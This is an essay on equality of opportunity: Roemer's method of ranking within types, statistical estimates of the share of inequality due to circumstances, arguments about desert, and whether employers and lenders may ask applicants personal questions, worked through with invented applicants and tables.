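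Suppose the planner thinks people are responsible for how much they care about their health, but not for being misled. She then sorts people into two types, those exposed to the campaign and those not exposed. The heaviest smokers in the unexposed type smoke 20 cigarettes a day, and the heaviest in the exposed type smoke 15. The planner counts them as having tried equally hard to stay healthy, since both rank worst in their type. The misled smokers are healthier, so the campaign appears to have helped them. If she had compared them only with informed people who also care about their health, the heaviest smokers among whom smoke 5 a day, she would have seen that it harmed them.

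The error arises because people exposed to the campaign also happen to care more about their health. Roemer's requirement of a causal theory is a partial defence, because a planner who knew how the campaign worked would not believe that it reduced smoking. But she would know this from her theory, not from the ranks, and would have to adjust the ranks accordingly. *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity* (2001), a working paper, argues more generally that the method confuses what people are responsible for with what they are not whenever the two are correlated.

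Hild and Voorhoeve think the same problem affects studies that divide people into types by their parents' education. They cite research suggesting that genetic differences are correlated with parental education but not caused by it. If so, equalising incomes between types would also compensate for differences in innate ability. A follower of Rawls, who allows talent to count, would regard this as a mistake. A luck egalitarian, who regards talent as a circumstance, would not object, but would still have to address the case of the smokers.

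### From a population to one applicant

Roemer believes that objections based on cases like these hold social science to too high a standard. He says of social scientists and policymakers, "We want to get things approximately right." He writes that philosophers enjoy inventing examples in which the planner has left out the circumstance that really explains a result. But any model of society omits something, and researchers have to rely partly on intuition to decide what.

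This is a fair defence of the uses for which he designed the method. Jenkins describes a study that applied the method to the schooling of young American men, grouped into four types by the education of their more educated parent. To give them equal opportunities to earn, the government would have to spend about five times as much on the least advantaged type as on the most advantaged ($5,360 compared with $1,110 at 1989 prices). If the list of circumstances was a little too short, the right amounts would differ somewhat, but spending more on the disadvantaged type could still be a good policy.

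In Roemer and Trannoy's health example, a planner can use types without anyone classifying individuals when they apply the policy. A quarter of the population is poor and the rest is rich. Both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis, and healthier habits reduce the risk of each disease. The health ministry has 3,000 dollars per person to spend. To maximise average life expectancy, it would spend 1,915 dollars on each case of cancer and 10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. To equalise opportunities for a long life, it would spend 686 dollars on each case of cancer and 13,027 on each case of tuberculosis. The second policy reduces the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor people at the same rank to less than a year.

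To calculate these amounts, the ministry needs data on income and habits from a sample of the population. A hospital then only has to diagnose the disease, because every patient with tuberculosis gets the same treatment. The ministry has deliberately ruled out policies that vary treatment by a patient's background or habits. Roemer and Trannoy use this to answer Elizabeth Anderson's charge that equal-opportunity policies require officials to make intrusive judgements about individuals.

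The company can't avoid such judgements if it ranks applicants within types. It has to know that Owen belongs to type A and Leila to type B, and it gives them different chances for that reason. Like the ministry, it could use data on types to decide where to advertise or which schools to support, and then choose by score. But it would be using Roemer's method to improve people's qualifications or widen the field of applicants, not to separate effort from luck in anyone's qualifications.

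A defender of ranking within types could reply that ordinary tests are also only approximately right about individuals. An applicant who scores 80 may turn out worse at the job than one who scores 75, and employers still use tests. But an employer can check a test by seeing how well the people it hired perform. It can't check in a similar way whether Leila tried as hard as Owen, because it has no measure of their effort apart from their ranks. If Leila performs better than her score predicted, the employer has a reason to improve the prediction, but it still doesn't know how hard she worked to reach 65.

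Roemer applies the method to public spending, but he also considers the fair treatment of people competing for desirable positions a major application, and mentions admission to universities and medical schools and the award of government contracts. He accepts that fairness to applicants can conflict with the interests of everyone who depends on them. Height is a matter of luck, but nobody seriously proposes giving short players equal opportunities to join professional basketball teams, because there are few players and millions of fans. Roemer would give short players equal opportunities in high school teams, since they might go on to become coaches.

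In Roemer's view, the balance depends on how soon a position leads to goods or services for the public. Early schooling should aim only to equalise children's achievements. Admission to high school should mostly equalise opportunities, and admission to medical school should consider both opportunity and merit. The examinations that qualify surgeons should test merit alone, because those who pass start operating on patients immediately. By this standard, the case for ranking Leila against others of her type is stronger for a training scheme, where she has time to catch up, than for the analyst's job Ines and Daniel want, where work begins at once.

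A meritocrat might object that lower admission standards for medical school lead to less skilled surgeons. Roemer regards this as a factual question. If admitting many disadvantaged students did make surgery worse, he would conclude that medical school is too late to correct the injustice and that governments have to begin when the students are younger.

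## How much of success can statistics assign to circumstance?

Economists also use Roemer's types to measure how much of a country's inequality is associated with people's circumstances, which they call inequality of opportunity. If this came to 40 per cent of income inequality, it would not follow that about 40 per cent of a typical applicant's qualifications are luck. The way economists calculate the figure helps to explain why.

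### From incomes to a percentage

*The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) describes the usual way to calculate the share of income inequality attributed to circumstances. Researchers predict each person's income from their circumstances, measure the inequality of the predicted incomes, and divide it by the inequality of actual incomes. In symbols, the share is I(E[Y | C]) / I(Y), where Y is income, C is circumstances and I is an index of inequality. A common choice for I is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it.

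Here is an invented country with eight inhabitants, whose incomes are in thousands.

| Parents | Childhood home | Higher earner | Lower earner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | City | 75 | 35 | 55 |
| Graduates | Village | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| Not graduates | City | 55 | 15 | 35 |
| Not graduates | Village | 45 | 5 | 25 |

The Gini coefficient of the eight actual incomes is 0.328. A researcher who knows only the parents' education predicts 50 for each graduate's child and 30 for everyone else. These predictions have a Gini of 0.125, which is 38 per cent of the Gini for actual incomes. If she also learns where people grew up, she predicts the averages in the last column, which have a Gini of 0.156. The share rises to 48 per cent, although nothing about the eight people has changed.

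With data on a whole population, dividing people into finer groups by their circumstances can raise the share of inequality attributed to circumstance but never lower it. An estimate that leaves out some circumstances is therefore a lower bound. The remaining inequality is a mixture of effort and unmeasured luck.

With a small sample, the error can go the other way. Suppose the researcher adds whether each person was born on an odd or an even date, and the higher earner in each row happens to have an odd birthday. Every type now has one member, so each prediction equals that person's actual income and circumstances seem to explain 100 per cent of inequality. Across millions of people, those with odd and even birthdays would have the same average income, but a survey samples only some of them. If incomes within a type have a standard deviation of 20, the average of four people drawn from it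 will typically be off by 10, and the average of 400 people by 1. These errors make types look further apart than they are. Brunori and colleagues point out that ten circumstances with three possible values each produce 59,049 types, far more than there are people in any of their national samples.

The share of inequality attributed to circumstances also depends on the index used to measure inequality. With variance, the average squared distance from the mean, circumstances explain 24 per cent of the inequality in the table, half the share found with the Gini index.

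### Letting the data choose the types

Researchers used to choose their own types, and could get very different results from the same survey. Brunori and colleagues compared three earlier studies of Europe that used the same 2011 survey. Two of these studies' rankings of 23 countries had a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The studies did not all define income the same way, but Brunori and colleagues think the choice of statistical model was probably a major cause of the disagreement.

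The researchers let an algorithm choose instead. It tests whether each circumstance is associated with income and splits the sample by the one with the strongest evidence, if that association is significant at the 1 per cent level after allowing for the number of tests. It then repeats the process within each group until no circumstance passes the test. The result is a regression tree, and its final groups serve as types. Because a slightly different sample can produce a very different tree, the researchers also averaged a "forest" of 200 trees, each grown on a random sample of about 60 per cent of the data.

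The study applied the method to people aged 30 to 60 in 31 European countries. The circumstances included sex, country of birth, parents' education and occupations, and whether the family owned its home when the person was 14. The study held back a third of each country's sample to test the predictions. Forests predicted these people's incomes best, and a standard regression's errors were 7.8 per cent larger on average. Compared with the forests, the regression overstated inequality of opportunity in 21 countries. Forests put Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries with the most equal opportunities, but the regression made them look similar to Germany and France.

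An algorithm can choose well among the circumstances recorded in a survey, but it can't add those the survey left out. Brunori and colleagues suggest treating a forest algorithm's estimate as the highest reliable lower bound the data allow.

### Estimates

*Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of comparable figures. It covers 196 household surveys, analysed with similar methods, from 72 countries with about two-thirds of the world's population. On average, circumstances accounted for 40.9 per cent of inequality, with a range from 18.9 per cent in Denmark in 2011 to 76.7 per cent in South Africa in 2017. The latest figure for the United States was 41.6 per cent.

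The OECD's *Levels and trends in inequality of opportunity* (2025) attributes at least a quarter of the inequality in household market income to circumstances, on average across 32 mostly rich countries. The share is below 15 per cent in Switzerland and several Nordic countries, and above 35 per cent in countries including the United States, Spain and Poland. In a separate exercise, counting the region where people now live as a circumstance raised the share by more than eight percentage points in Finland, France, Italy and Spain. The OECD uses current region as a stand-in for where people grew up, since many adults stay near their birthplace. But someone who moved to Paris for a better job chose that region, so part of the increase may reflect effort.

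Circumstance can account for a high share of income inequality even when it makes only a modest difference to incomes. According to the OECD, Czechia and Slovakia have fairly high shares partly because their incomes are fairly equal, so even a modest gap between types is a large part of total inequality. If a country reduced income differences within each type but left the gaps between types unchanged, the share due to circumstance would rise even though background affected incomes no more than before.

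Surveys also reach people at different ages, and a trainee surgeon of 28 may earn less than a shop manager of 50. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) corrects for this in data on 27,301 people in Spain by estimating how income changes with age within each type, assuming the pattern is the same for younger and older generations.

Sweden's population registers avoid many of these problems. In *The Relationship Between Intergenerational Mobility and Equality of Opportunity*, Adermon, Brandén and Nybom (2025) used forests to predict long-run income from a large set of circumstances recorded in several registers. Circumstances accounted for 39 per cent of inequality. The researchers also estimated how closely children's incomes follow their fathers' in each of Sweden's 126 local labour markets. Opportunities tended to be more unequal where this link was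 stronger, with a correlation above 0.8. The figures may therefore be a good guide to which places have more equal opportunities, even if the exact share is uncertain.

Another Swedish register study covered about 370,000 men and women born between 1952 and 1964. It sorted them by sex, parental income and education, family structure, number of siblings, IQ and non-cognitive ability, which gives 2,304 possible types. The ability scores came from military enlistment tests, which few women took, so the researchers used brothers' scores for both sexes. Circumstances accounted for up to 38 per cent of income inequality, and sex alone for up to 13 per cent.

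The non-cognitive score came from an interview in which a psychologist assessed qualities such as responsibility and persistence. The researchers counted it as a circumstance because, in Roemer's terms, they set the age of consent at 18. When they left out both ability scores, the share due to circumstances, measured by the Gini, fell from 31 to 22.5 per cent among men and from 25 to 17 per cent among women. A selector who rewarded Daniel's persistence would therefore be rewarding something the researchers counted as luck.

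An upper bound would show how much these estimates could be missing. Kuikka and Thaning (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity in Education, Occupation, Income, and Wealth*, aimed to estimate both bounds for Sweden, using machine learning alongside models that follow individuals and siblings over time. One way to estimate an upper bound is to treat everything about a person that stays constant over time as circumstance. This includes the influence of an unrecorded inspiring neighbour, but also a lifelong habit of hard work, so the figure is likely to be too high. Comparing siblings captures everything they share, measured or not, but misses circumstances that differ between them, such as birth order. Adermon and colleagues found a sibling correlation of 0.27 for income, meaning that 27 per cent of the variance was associated with factors that siblings share. This figure is not directly comparable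 with a share of the Gini.

### Average prospects or equal effort

Most of these estimates compare the average incomes of types, which represent what a person could expect before anyone knows how hard they will work. Economists call this the ex ante approach. The ex post approach compares people who made the same effort, usually identified by Roemer's method of ranking people within types. Ferreira and colleagues explain that researchers using this approach divide each person's income by the average for everyone at the same rank, then measure the remaining inequality.

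In the table, the four higher earners average 60 and the four lower earners average 20. The best paid of the higher earners has less than twice the income of the worst paid (75 compared with 45), while the best paid of the lower earners has seven times the income of the worst paid (35 compared with 5). Using the same incomes, circumstances and inequality index, the ex post measure attributes 70 per cent of inequality to circumstance and the ex ante measure attributes 48 per cent.

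The two approaches rest on different versions of the compensation principle, which holds that society should make up for inequality due to circumstances. A separate reward principle concerns what people should gain from effort. In the version associated with the French economist Marc Fleurbaey, the state should not redistribute between people who differ only in effort, so everyone with the same circumstances should pay the same tax or receive the same benefit. The usual ex ante measure is based on a weaker version. It uses only each type's average income, so how income is divided within a type does not affect it.

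Fleurbaey's work shows that compensation and reward can conflict. Suppose graduates' children earn 80 with high effort and 40 with low effort, while other people earn 40 and 20. To equalise incomes among people who made the same effort, the government must move 20 from a graduate's child to another person if both made a high effort, but only 10 if both made a low effort. Two graduates' children would then pay different taxes only because one worked harder, which breaks the reward principle.

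If the government instead takes 15 from every graduate's child and gives 15 to everyone else, it respects the reward principle. Both types now average 45, so opportunities are equal ex ante. But among people who made a high effort, the graduates' children still have 65 against 55, and among those who made a low effort, they now have 25 against 35.

The conflict arises because effort raises income more for graduates' children. It would disappear if a person's circumstances added the same amount to their income at every level of effort. An employer can divide Ines's score into a luck part and an effort part only if the same condition holds. If it fails, a government must choose which principle to give up, and collecting more data won't settle that choice.

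### When circumstance also affects effort

Most of these estimates include the effect of circumstances on effort in the share assigned to circumstances. Adermon and colleagues write earnings as f[C, E(C, w), u], where C is circumstances, E is effort, w is whatever influences effort independently of circumstances, and u is chance. If children of graduates earn more partly because they study more, the income predicted from C includes the extra income from studying. This follows Roemer's view, but other philosophers would treat the effect on effort differently.

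In a 2013 study of health in France, Florence Jusot, Sandy Tubeuf and Alain Trannoy used lifestyle as a measure of effort and compared three ways to handle its correlation with circumstances. The first follows Roemer and counts as circumstance the part of people's lifestyles that their backgrounds predict. The second follows the British philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that effort deserves its reward even when upbringing encouraged it, so it leaves the lifestyle measures unadjusted. The third draws on the political theorist Adam Swift, who accepts some of what parents pass on to their children as legitimate, so it removes from circumstances the part that is correlated with effort.

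An invented example shows how much the choice of treatment could matter. Suppose health is the sum of a circumstance part with a variance of 4 and an effort part with a variance of 2. If their covariance is 1, the total variance is 4 + 2 + (2 × 1) = 8. Roemer's treatment assigns 6.25 of the 8 to circumstance, Barry's assigns 5 and Swift's assigns 3.5. The table also gives the results for a covariance of 0.1.

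| Treatment | Circumstance share, covariance 1 | Circumstance share, covariance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roemer: overlap counts as circumstance | 78% | 68% |
| Barry: each part takes half the overlap | 63% | 66% |
| Swift: overlap counts as effort | 44% | 64% |

Background can influence effort, and researchers must choose whether to count that influence as circumstance or as effort. Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy found that this choice made little difference to how much of the explained inequality in health they attributed to each. We would expect this if background only weakly predicted the lifestyle habits they measured. The choice might matter much more for qualifications, because circumstances can strongly affect how hard people work. In Andre's experiment, for example, workers did more than three times as many tasks when a lottery gave them the higher rate of pay.

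### Genes

Few of the surveys behind these estimates include genetic data, though nobody chooses their genes. Researchers can now combine many small associations between genetic variants and an outcome into a single score, called a polygenic index. Aysu Okbay and colleagues built one in 2022 using data from about three million people, and it explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variance in years of schooling. Adding such an index to the circumstances measured could raise the lower bound, but by less than this if parents' education already predicts some of the same differences.

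Genetic associations with schooling come only partly from a child's own biology. In a 2018 study of Icelandic families, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants parents carried but had not passed on still predicted their children's schooling, with an effect about 30 per cent as large as that of the variants the children inherited. This is probably because the parents' genes affected the homes they provided. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a more extreme case, a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would predict poor reading there because of the policy.

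Whether genes count as a circumstance depends on what equality of opportunity means. Adermon and colleagues cite Swift's argument that children's incomes would still somewhat resemble their parents' in a perfectly fair society, because children inherit abilities and values. A follower of Rawls could agree and not count genetic talent as a circumstance, while a luck egalitarian would count it.

The dispute affects what a high estimate of genetic influence implies. According to Roemer and Trannoy, Arthur Jensen and Richard Herrnstein argued around 1970 that inequality was mainly due to differences in intelligence, so equalising opportunities could do little to reduce it. The economist Samuel Bowles replied that nearly all income inequality came from unequal opportunities, not from the heritability of IQ. A luck egalitarian would attribute the inequality to luck whichever of them was right.

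Genetic data also make it harder to define effort. If some variants help to predict which pupils persist with difficult work, a researcher who counts genes as circumstances moves part of that persistence from effort to luck. Better genetic prediction would move more of it. This is the regression principle in statistical form. Statistics can't establish whether people are responsible for a trait that their genes helped to produce.

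### Two people of the same type

Even a perfect estimate for a population would not divide one person's success into effort and luck. The two people in the first row of the income table, here called Nadia and Felix, both have graduate parents and grew up in a city, but Nadia earns 75 and Felix earns 35. Circumstances account for 48 per cent of the inequality among the eight inhabitants. If 48 per cent of each person's income were luck, Nadia would owe 36 to luck and Felix 17, even though their measured circumstances are the same.

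A more careful analyst would compare their type with the whole population. Their type averages 55 and the population averages 40, so the analyst might subtract 15 from both Nadia's and Felix's figures. That leaves Nadia with 60 and Felix with 20, still 40 apart. As with Roemer's ranks, the analyst would have to attribute the whole gap to effort, even if it came from luck that the survey didn't record. Perhaps Nadia's godmother recommended her for her first job, and Felix was ill during his final exams.

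The deduction of 15 may also be wrong for both of them, because it is an average. Nadia's parents might have helped her with homework every evening, adding 30 to her income, while Felix's parents were rarely at home and added nothing. Knowing someone's type also doesn't improve a guess about their income much, because the standard deviation of income is about 23 across the whole population and 20 within each type.

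A circumstance can contribute a great deal to each person's success and still explain none of the variation in success across a population. If every child in a country had equally good mathematics teaching, teaching would explain none of the differences in their test scores, even though most pupils would have learned much of their algebra from their teachers.

The same problem arises with the test that Ines and Daniel took. If the insurance company learned that schooling and parents' education explained 40 per cent of the variation in scores, it could reasonably conclude that applicants' backgrounds were closely related to their results, but it still wouldn't know whether Ines owed 10, 30 or 50 of her 82 points to her tutor.

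## Can a selector find out how hard someone tried, and may it ask?

Suppose that exactly 52 of Ines's 82 points are due to effort, and 62 of Daniel's 74. These would be facts about the applicants, as their heights are, but the insurance company has only a short file on each and an hour for an interview to find them out.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of desert, meaning what people ought to get for things they can claim credit for. According to a familiar argument, genes and environment influence everything people do, so nobody deserves anything. The regression principle leads to much the same conclusion. In *The Epistemological Argument against Desert*, Moriarty (2005) examines a more modest argument, which he finds more plausible: genes and environment undermine some claims to desert, or weaken all of them to some extent, but we do not know which claims or by how much.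 Someone who accepts this can agree that Daniel deserves credit for his evenings of study and still doubt that anyone can say how much.

Rawls thought this made it impracticable to reward effort. Gifted people are more likely to try hard, he wrote, and "there seems to be no way to discount for their greater good fortune". As Arneson reads him, in private life we may sometimes know enough about a person to judge what they are responsible for, but public institutions can't get the information to judge how deserving people have been over their whole lives. An employer has to judge only one application, but it knows much less about Daniel than his sister, who saw him studying. Bertram finds another obstacle in Rawls, which is that reasonable people disagree about what makes someone deserving. One interviewer might admire Daniel's evenings with a textbook, and another his shifts in the warehouse.

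The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that anyone could separate, in practice, what people achieve by free choice from what they owe to natural gifts and favourable circumstances. He concluded that justice could aim only to reward people for the worth of the services they intend to provide. In *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, Miller finds both claims plausible but rejects the arguments Sidgwick and Rawls gave for dropping desert as a principle of justice.

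Miller thinks Rawls wrongly assumed that people can deserve a reward for using their abilities only if they also deserve the abilities. A surgeon could reply that she did not earn her steady hands but chose to train them and use them to heal people. Rawls also thought that effort and contribution were rival grounds for reward, which only a higher principle could weigh against each other. Miller answers that a school can give one prize for the best results and another for trying hardest. Instead of calculating what each person deserves, a society can remove the things that predictably give people too much or too little, such as discrimination and monopolies, although Miller accepts that hiring committees have to apply desert more directly.

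These replies defend a kind of desert that doesn't require separating effort from luck. If the surgeon's undeserved gifts can contribute to what she deserves, so can Ines's gift for numbers, and a committee that followed Miller could hire Ines for her 82 points. Giving two prizes, as the school does, wouldn't help the insurance company either, because it has only one job to give.

### Is a rough measure good enough?

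Moriarty's own reply is more useful to a defender of the split. He stresses the importance of justice relative to efficiency, so the cost of finding out what people deserve need not settle the matter, and he proposes a practical way to measure desert. Baiasu (2021), in *Distributive justice and the epistemological argument against desert*, explains that the measure uses Roemer's types. Suppose research shows that four things affect achievement at high school: the quality of the teachers, class size, native ability and how much pupils think their parents expect of them. A college would sort applicants into types by these four factors, and those who ranked highest within their types would deserve the places. Moriarty admits that the method will make mistakes, but he expects it to make fewer as researchers identify more factors.

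Baiasu doubts that it must. He imagines three applicants, P, Q and R, competing for two places. Their centiles change as researchers discover more influences on achievement.

| Factors corrected for | P | Q | R | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 60 | 70 | 80 | Q and R |
| IQ and teaching | 70 | 60 | 50 | P and Q |
| IQ, teaching and parents' expectations | 50 | 80 | 60 | Q and R |

If the last row is the just result, the college was right at first and became wrong when it corrected for teaching, even though teaching did matter. This can happen when two kinds of luck work in opposite directions. Suppose the lack of a mathematics teacher lowered Daniel's score by 10 points and his uncle's example raised it by 8. A full correction would raise his score from 74 to 76. A company that knew only about the teacher would raise it to 84, which is further from 76 than the original 74 was.

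Moriarty could answer that one bad result doesn't refute a claim about what is likely. Over thousands of applicants, correcting for another real influence should usually reduce the average error. But this answer works only if the selector can measure the influences, and a job application reveals at most one of the four in the example, the name of the school. The company would have to test each applicant's native ability, ask how much their parents had expected of them, and find the scores of many other people with the same answers.

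Without all that, the company would have to guess. Suppose the errors in its estimates of effort and in its test scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 15 points and 4 points. If the company has no other evidence, there is about a 68 per cent chance that Daniel tried harder than Ines, and about a 92 per cent chance that Ines is better at the work. Someone who cares enough about justice might still choose Daniel, since 68 per cent is better than chance. However, the company can't check its estimates of effort as it can check its test, so the true probability that Daniel tried harder could be 55 per cent without the company knowing.

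Baiasu concludes that we should distribute goods by desert only when they are not crucial to people's lives. He would also choose a neurosurgeon on performance alone, ignoring how much credit the candidates deserve for it. A job that someone needs to pay the rent seems crucial, so his advice gives most employers a reason to ignore effort.

Medical ethicists have a similar debate about whether to give scarce treatment to patients who are not to blame for their illness. *Bolstering the epistemic argument against desert-based medical resource allocation* proposes that hospitals should use information in these decisions only if they can get it for most of the patients they are comparing, with at least a moderate probability that it is accurate. Information in job applications often fails this test because applicants mention different things. If Daniel's cover letter describes his school and Ines's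 doesn't mention her tutor, the company compares them knowing about his school but not her tutor.

The article argues that exact ties between patients are too rare to justify collecting unreliable evidence of effort, though it accepts that such evidence might be better than nothing for breaking one. Ties are more common in hiring. If 200 people take a test with whole marks from 0 to 100, at least two of them must get the same mark. Breaking a tie by effort would not lower the measured skill of the person hired, so this may be the best use for a rough estimate of effort. Applicants would still have a reason to try to influence the estimate.

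### When hardship earns points

The company deducted 30 points from Ines's score for her upbringing and 12 from Daniel's. If it relies on what applicants report, Ines can leave out the tutor. If the company then deducted only 12 points from her score, she would get 70 and beat Daniel's 62. Comparing hours of study wouldn't help. Ines studied for 41 hours and Daniel for 74, but nobody recorded their hours, so she could write 80 on the form.

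Applicants who expected this could also spend more hours at their desks without learning more. Miller points out that effort makes a person deserving only if they direct it intelligently towards a valuable result. An employer would therefore have to judge how well applicants used their time as well as how much they spent.

Exaggeration harms the people the split is supposed to help. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants suffered a hardship that should earn them 10 points, and 30 of the others falsely claim the same hardship. The employer can't tell which claims are true but knows that only 20 of the 50 are, so it gives every claimant the average of 4 points. Those who suffered the hardship lose 6 points each, and the 30 who lied move ahead of honest applicants who had the same scores.

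An employer could limit itself to facts it can check, such as a school's examination results. These are weak evidence about the individual, since a pupil at a struggling school may have had a private tutor. Details such as who helped with homework or what happened at home would be better evidence, but they are the hardest to check.

Patients have a similar incentive when doctors ask about their habits, and the article on medical resources cites some evidence that they underreport their drinking and smoking. Some evidence also comes from American universities, which often ask applicants for a personal essay. In a *New York Times* article summarised by Georgetown University, Elijah Megginson, a high school student in Brooklyn, wrote that teachers and advisers told him that growing up in a poor and violent neighbourhood without an involved father would help his applications. He tried to write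 about the struggles he had overcome, but it "didn't feel good".

A student at Texas Christian University gives a similar account in TCU 360's *My Trauma Isn't Transactional*. The student's application essay described true events that had mattered little, and it "grossly misrepresented" the student's real experiences. Later, as an intern in the admissions office, the student saw some applicants answer a question with stories of success and others answer it with stories of hardship. The stories of hardship were almost always from Black applicants. A university that checked the student's essay would have found no false statements, because the essay distorted how much the events had mattered. A selector would have to know how much they mattered to decide how many points to give them.

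There is weaker evidence that applicants pad their hours. *When college applicants become fictional characters*, a commentary in the school newspaper Demon Tattler, cites a survey in which the number of volunteer hours was the most common exaggeration among people who admitted misrepresenting themselves. Neither this second-hand report nor the two personal accounts show how common the practice is, and none of them concerns jobs or loans.

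An opinion article in UnHerd (2022) argues that wealthy applicants may also be better at telling stories of hardship. It cites a Stanford study that found family income was more closely correlated with the content of admissions essays than with SAT scores. This correlation doesn't show that wealthy applicants write more persuasively, since they may just write about different subjects. AI has since made good prose easier to produce. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports on a review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college. The essays' language became more alike after AI tools appeared in 2022, and poorer applicants were more likely to submit essays written with AI. These tools may reduce any advantage wealthy applicants have in style, but they also make an essay a worse guide to the applicant.

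### Is it wrong to ask?

Even if applicants always told the truth, a selector might have no right to question them. In 1998 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised this objection to luck egalitarian welfare policies. He imagined someone who can't find a job when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for benefits, this person must convince officials that he has done his best and failed for lack of talent. Wolff called this a "shameful revelation". According to Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, Wolff saw it as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits even in an ideal egalitarian society.

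In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that sends out compensation cheques with letters of explanation. The board writes to untalented citizens, "Your talents are too meager to command much market value." She argues that leaving out the letters would not remove the insult, because everybody would know why these people were getting the money. To claim it, they would have to display evidence of their own inferiority, which she compares to grovelling. She also accuses luck egalitarians of making "demeaning and intrusive judgments" about people's capacity for responsibility.

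Job applicants expect employers to judge their abilities, but separating effort from luck would require them to reveal stranger things about themselves. Luck egalitarians count talent as luck, so if two applicants have the same score and the same upbringing, the less talented one must have worked harder for it. He would gain by persuading the interviewer that he is naturally slow, while also having to persuade her that he would make a good analyst. Daniel's classmate Kit, whose father hit him for reading, would have to tell a stranger about the violence to explain his poor record. Making the question optional wouldn't leave him free to keep quiet, because he would lose the points he could earn by answering.

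Anderson does not object to every judgement of responsibility. *Reply* (Anderson 1999), a response to her critics, defends giving scarce organs to the patients who will gain the most years of life, even if a liver goes to an alcoholic. She argues that doctors would force gravely ill people into a "degrading moral competition" if they had to decide whether a smoker deserved a heart more than someone who ate fatty food and never exercised. But she limits this objection to what the state owes its citizens. She says other institutions may distribute other goods by finer judgements of responsibility, and calls these matters of "local justice".

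Her objection, as she states it, therefore doesn't seem to cover private employers. Her reasons, dignity and privacy, are still relevant to hiring. She gives a friend reproaching a smoker as an example of acceptable judgement, but the smoker can ignore the friend more easily than someone who needs work can ignore an interviewer. State universities and public employers are harder to classify, because the state is asking, but a university place or a government job isn't a basic entitlement of every citizen.

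The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that luck egalitarians could treat respect as one ideal to balance against fairness, which is close to Wolff's own position. Those who care about welfare could add that shame makes unlucky people worse off, so their own theory gives them a reason not to collect the information. Firth points out that both replies accept that fairness and respect conflict, and she denies that they have to. In her view, people feel shame when they believe they lack a quality they need to have value as a person. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not believe that their value depended on marketable talents, so they could admit to lacking them without shame.

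Firth accepts that people in present societies would feel ashamed, and that it is sometimes best to give up a little fairness to protect respect. Employers deal with people in present societies, so these concessions apply to them. Firth also sets privacy aside, so she does not answer Kit's complaint. He may feel no shame about what his father did and still think it is none of the company's business.

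If respect and fairness are both values to weigh, whether a selector may ask depends on the question. Asking which school someone attended is hardly intrusive, since most applicants put it on their CVs, but asking whether a parent was violent is a serious intrusion. However, the employer would learn much less about how hard Kit found it to study from the name of the school than from the answer about a parent.

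### Policies that need no personal questions

Roemer thinks Anderson and the philosopher Norman Daniels, who made a similar objection, misunderstand how a planner would use his method. Because his health ministry treats everyone with the same disease alike, doctors don't have to ask about income or habits, which protects patients' privacy and trust in their doctors. If the ministry needs private information, it can collect it from a small random sample of patients and try different treatments on them. It can then calculate how much better the treatments would be if doctors knew each patient's background and habits, and decide whether the improvement is worth the intrusion.

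An employer such as the insurance company could borrow the idea of a sample and ask 500 past applicants, anonymously, about their schools, tutors and hours of study. The applicants would have little reason to exaggerate, because their answers could no longer affect their chances. The company might learn that people whose schools lacked a mathematics teacher scored nine points lower on average. But to use this in Daniel's favour, it would have to ask about his school, and it would give the same nine points to a classmate who had a private tutor.

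The ministry's rule of equal treatment is harder to apply to hiring. The nearest equivalent would be to treat everyone with the same qualifications alike, whatever their circumstances or effort. Formal equality of opportunity already requires this, and it would rule out separating effort from luck. The ministry can follow such a rule and still help the poor by spending more on tuberculosis, which only they get.

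A test score does not identify disadvantaged people in this way. If the sample showed that scores on one section of the test depended heavily on private tuition, the company could drop that section for everyone. If the section didn't predict performance at work, even an employer with no interest in luck should drop it. If it did, dropping it would make the company worse at choosing analysts, and the company still wouldn't know how hard any applicant had worked.

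Lenders may have a closer equivalent to tuberculosis. The earlier borrower had to pay 36 per cent interest because of an old hospital bill. To find out whether she was responsible for the debt, a lender would have to ask about her illness and whether she could have afforded insurance. It could instead ignore unpaid hospital bills in everyone's credit record, on the ground that most people who have them were unlucky. No borrower would have to explain the debt or be judged for it, but some who had turned down cheap insurance would benefit too, and the lender would lose money if such bills predicted default.

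## Should jobs and loans go to people who would have been qualified?

Suppose the insurance company knew everything about its applicants' lives, including that Daniel would have scored 90 on its test if he had grown up in Ines's house. That 90 is his counterfactual qualification, the qualification he would have had under different circumstances. It is higher than Ines's 82, so a company that wanted to cancel the effect of luck might give him the job, even though he would do the work of someone who scored 74.

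Arif Khan and colleagues think the split between effort and luck should be rejected even if someone could carry it out, because "employers need candidates who are qualified, not candidates who would have been qualified", and banks need customers who will repay. The further a counterfactual score is from the actual one, the less useful it is to a decision-maker. An effort score has the same problem, since Daniel's 62 doesn't describe the analyst the company would be hiring.

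The company loses only if the correction changes its decision. If the correction added 16 points to everybody's score, the company would hire the same person as before. It loses eight points of skill because the correction adds 16 points to Daniel's score and none to Ines's. A lender faces more risk because it has to decide whether each applicant is safe enough. Even a correction that helped every applicant equally would lead it to approve some people who are unlikely to repay.

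### Who pays for the loan?

In an illustrative case, a lender earns 1,000 dollars when a borrower repays and loses 5,000 when a borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the lender's expected profit is 1,000(1 − p) − 5,000p, or 1,000 − 6,000p. The lender breaks even when p is one in six, about 16.7 per cent.

Marta wants a loan to buy a delivery van. She often turns down work to look after her father, who has dementia, so her income is irregular and her risk of default is 25 per cent. If her father had stayed well, it would have been 10 per cent. A lender that assessed her at 10 per cent would expect to earn 400 dollars from her loan, but at her actual risk it would lose 500 dollars on average.

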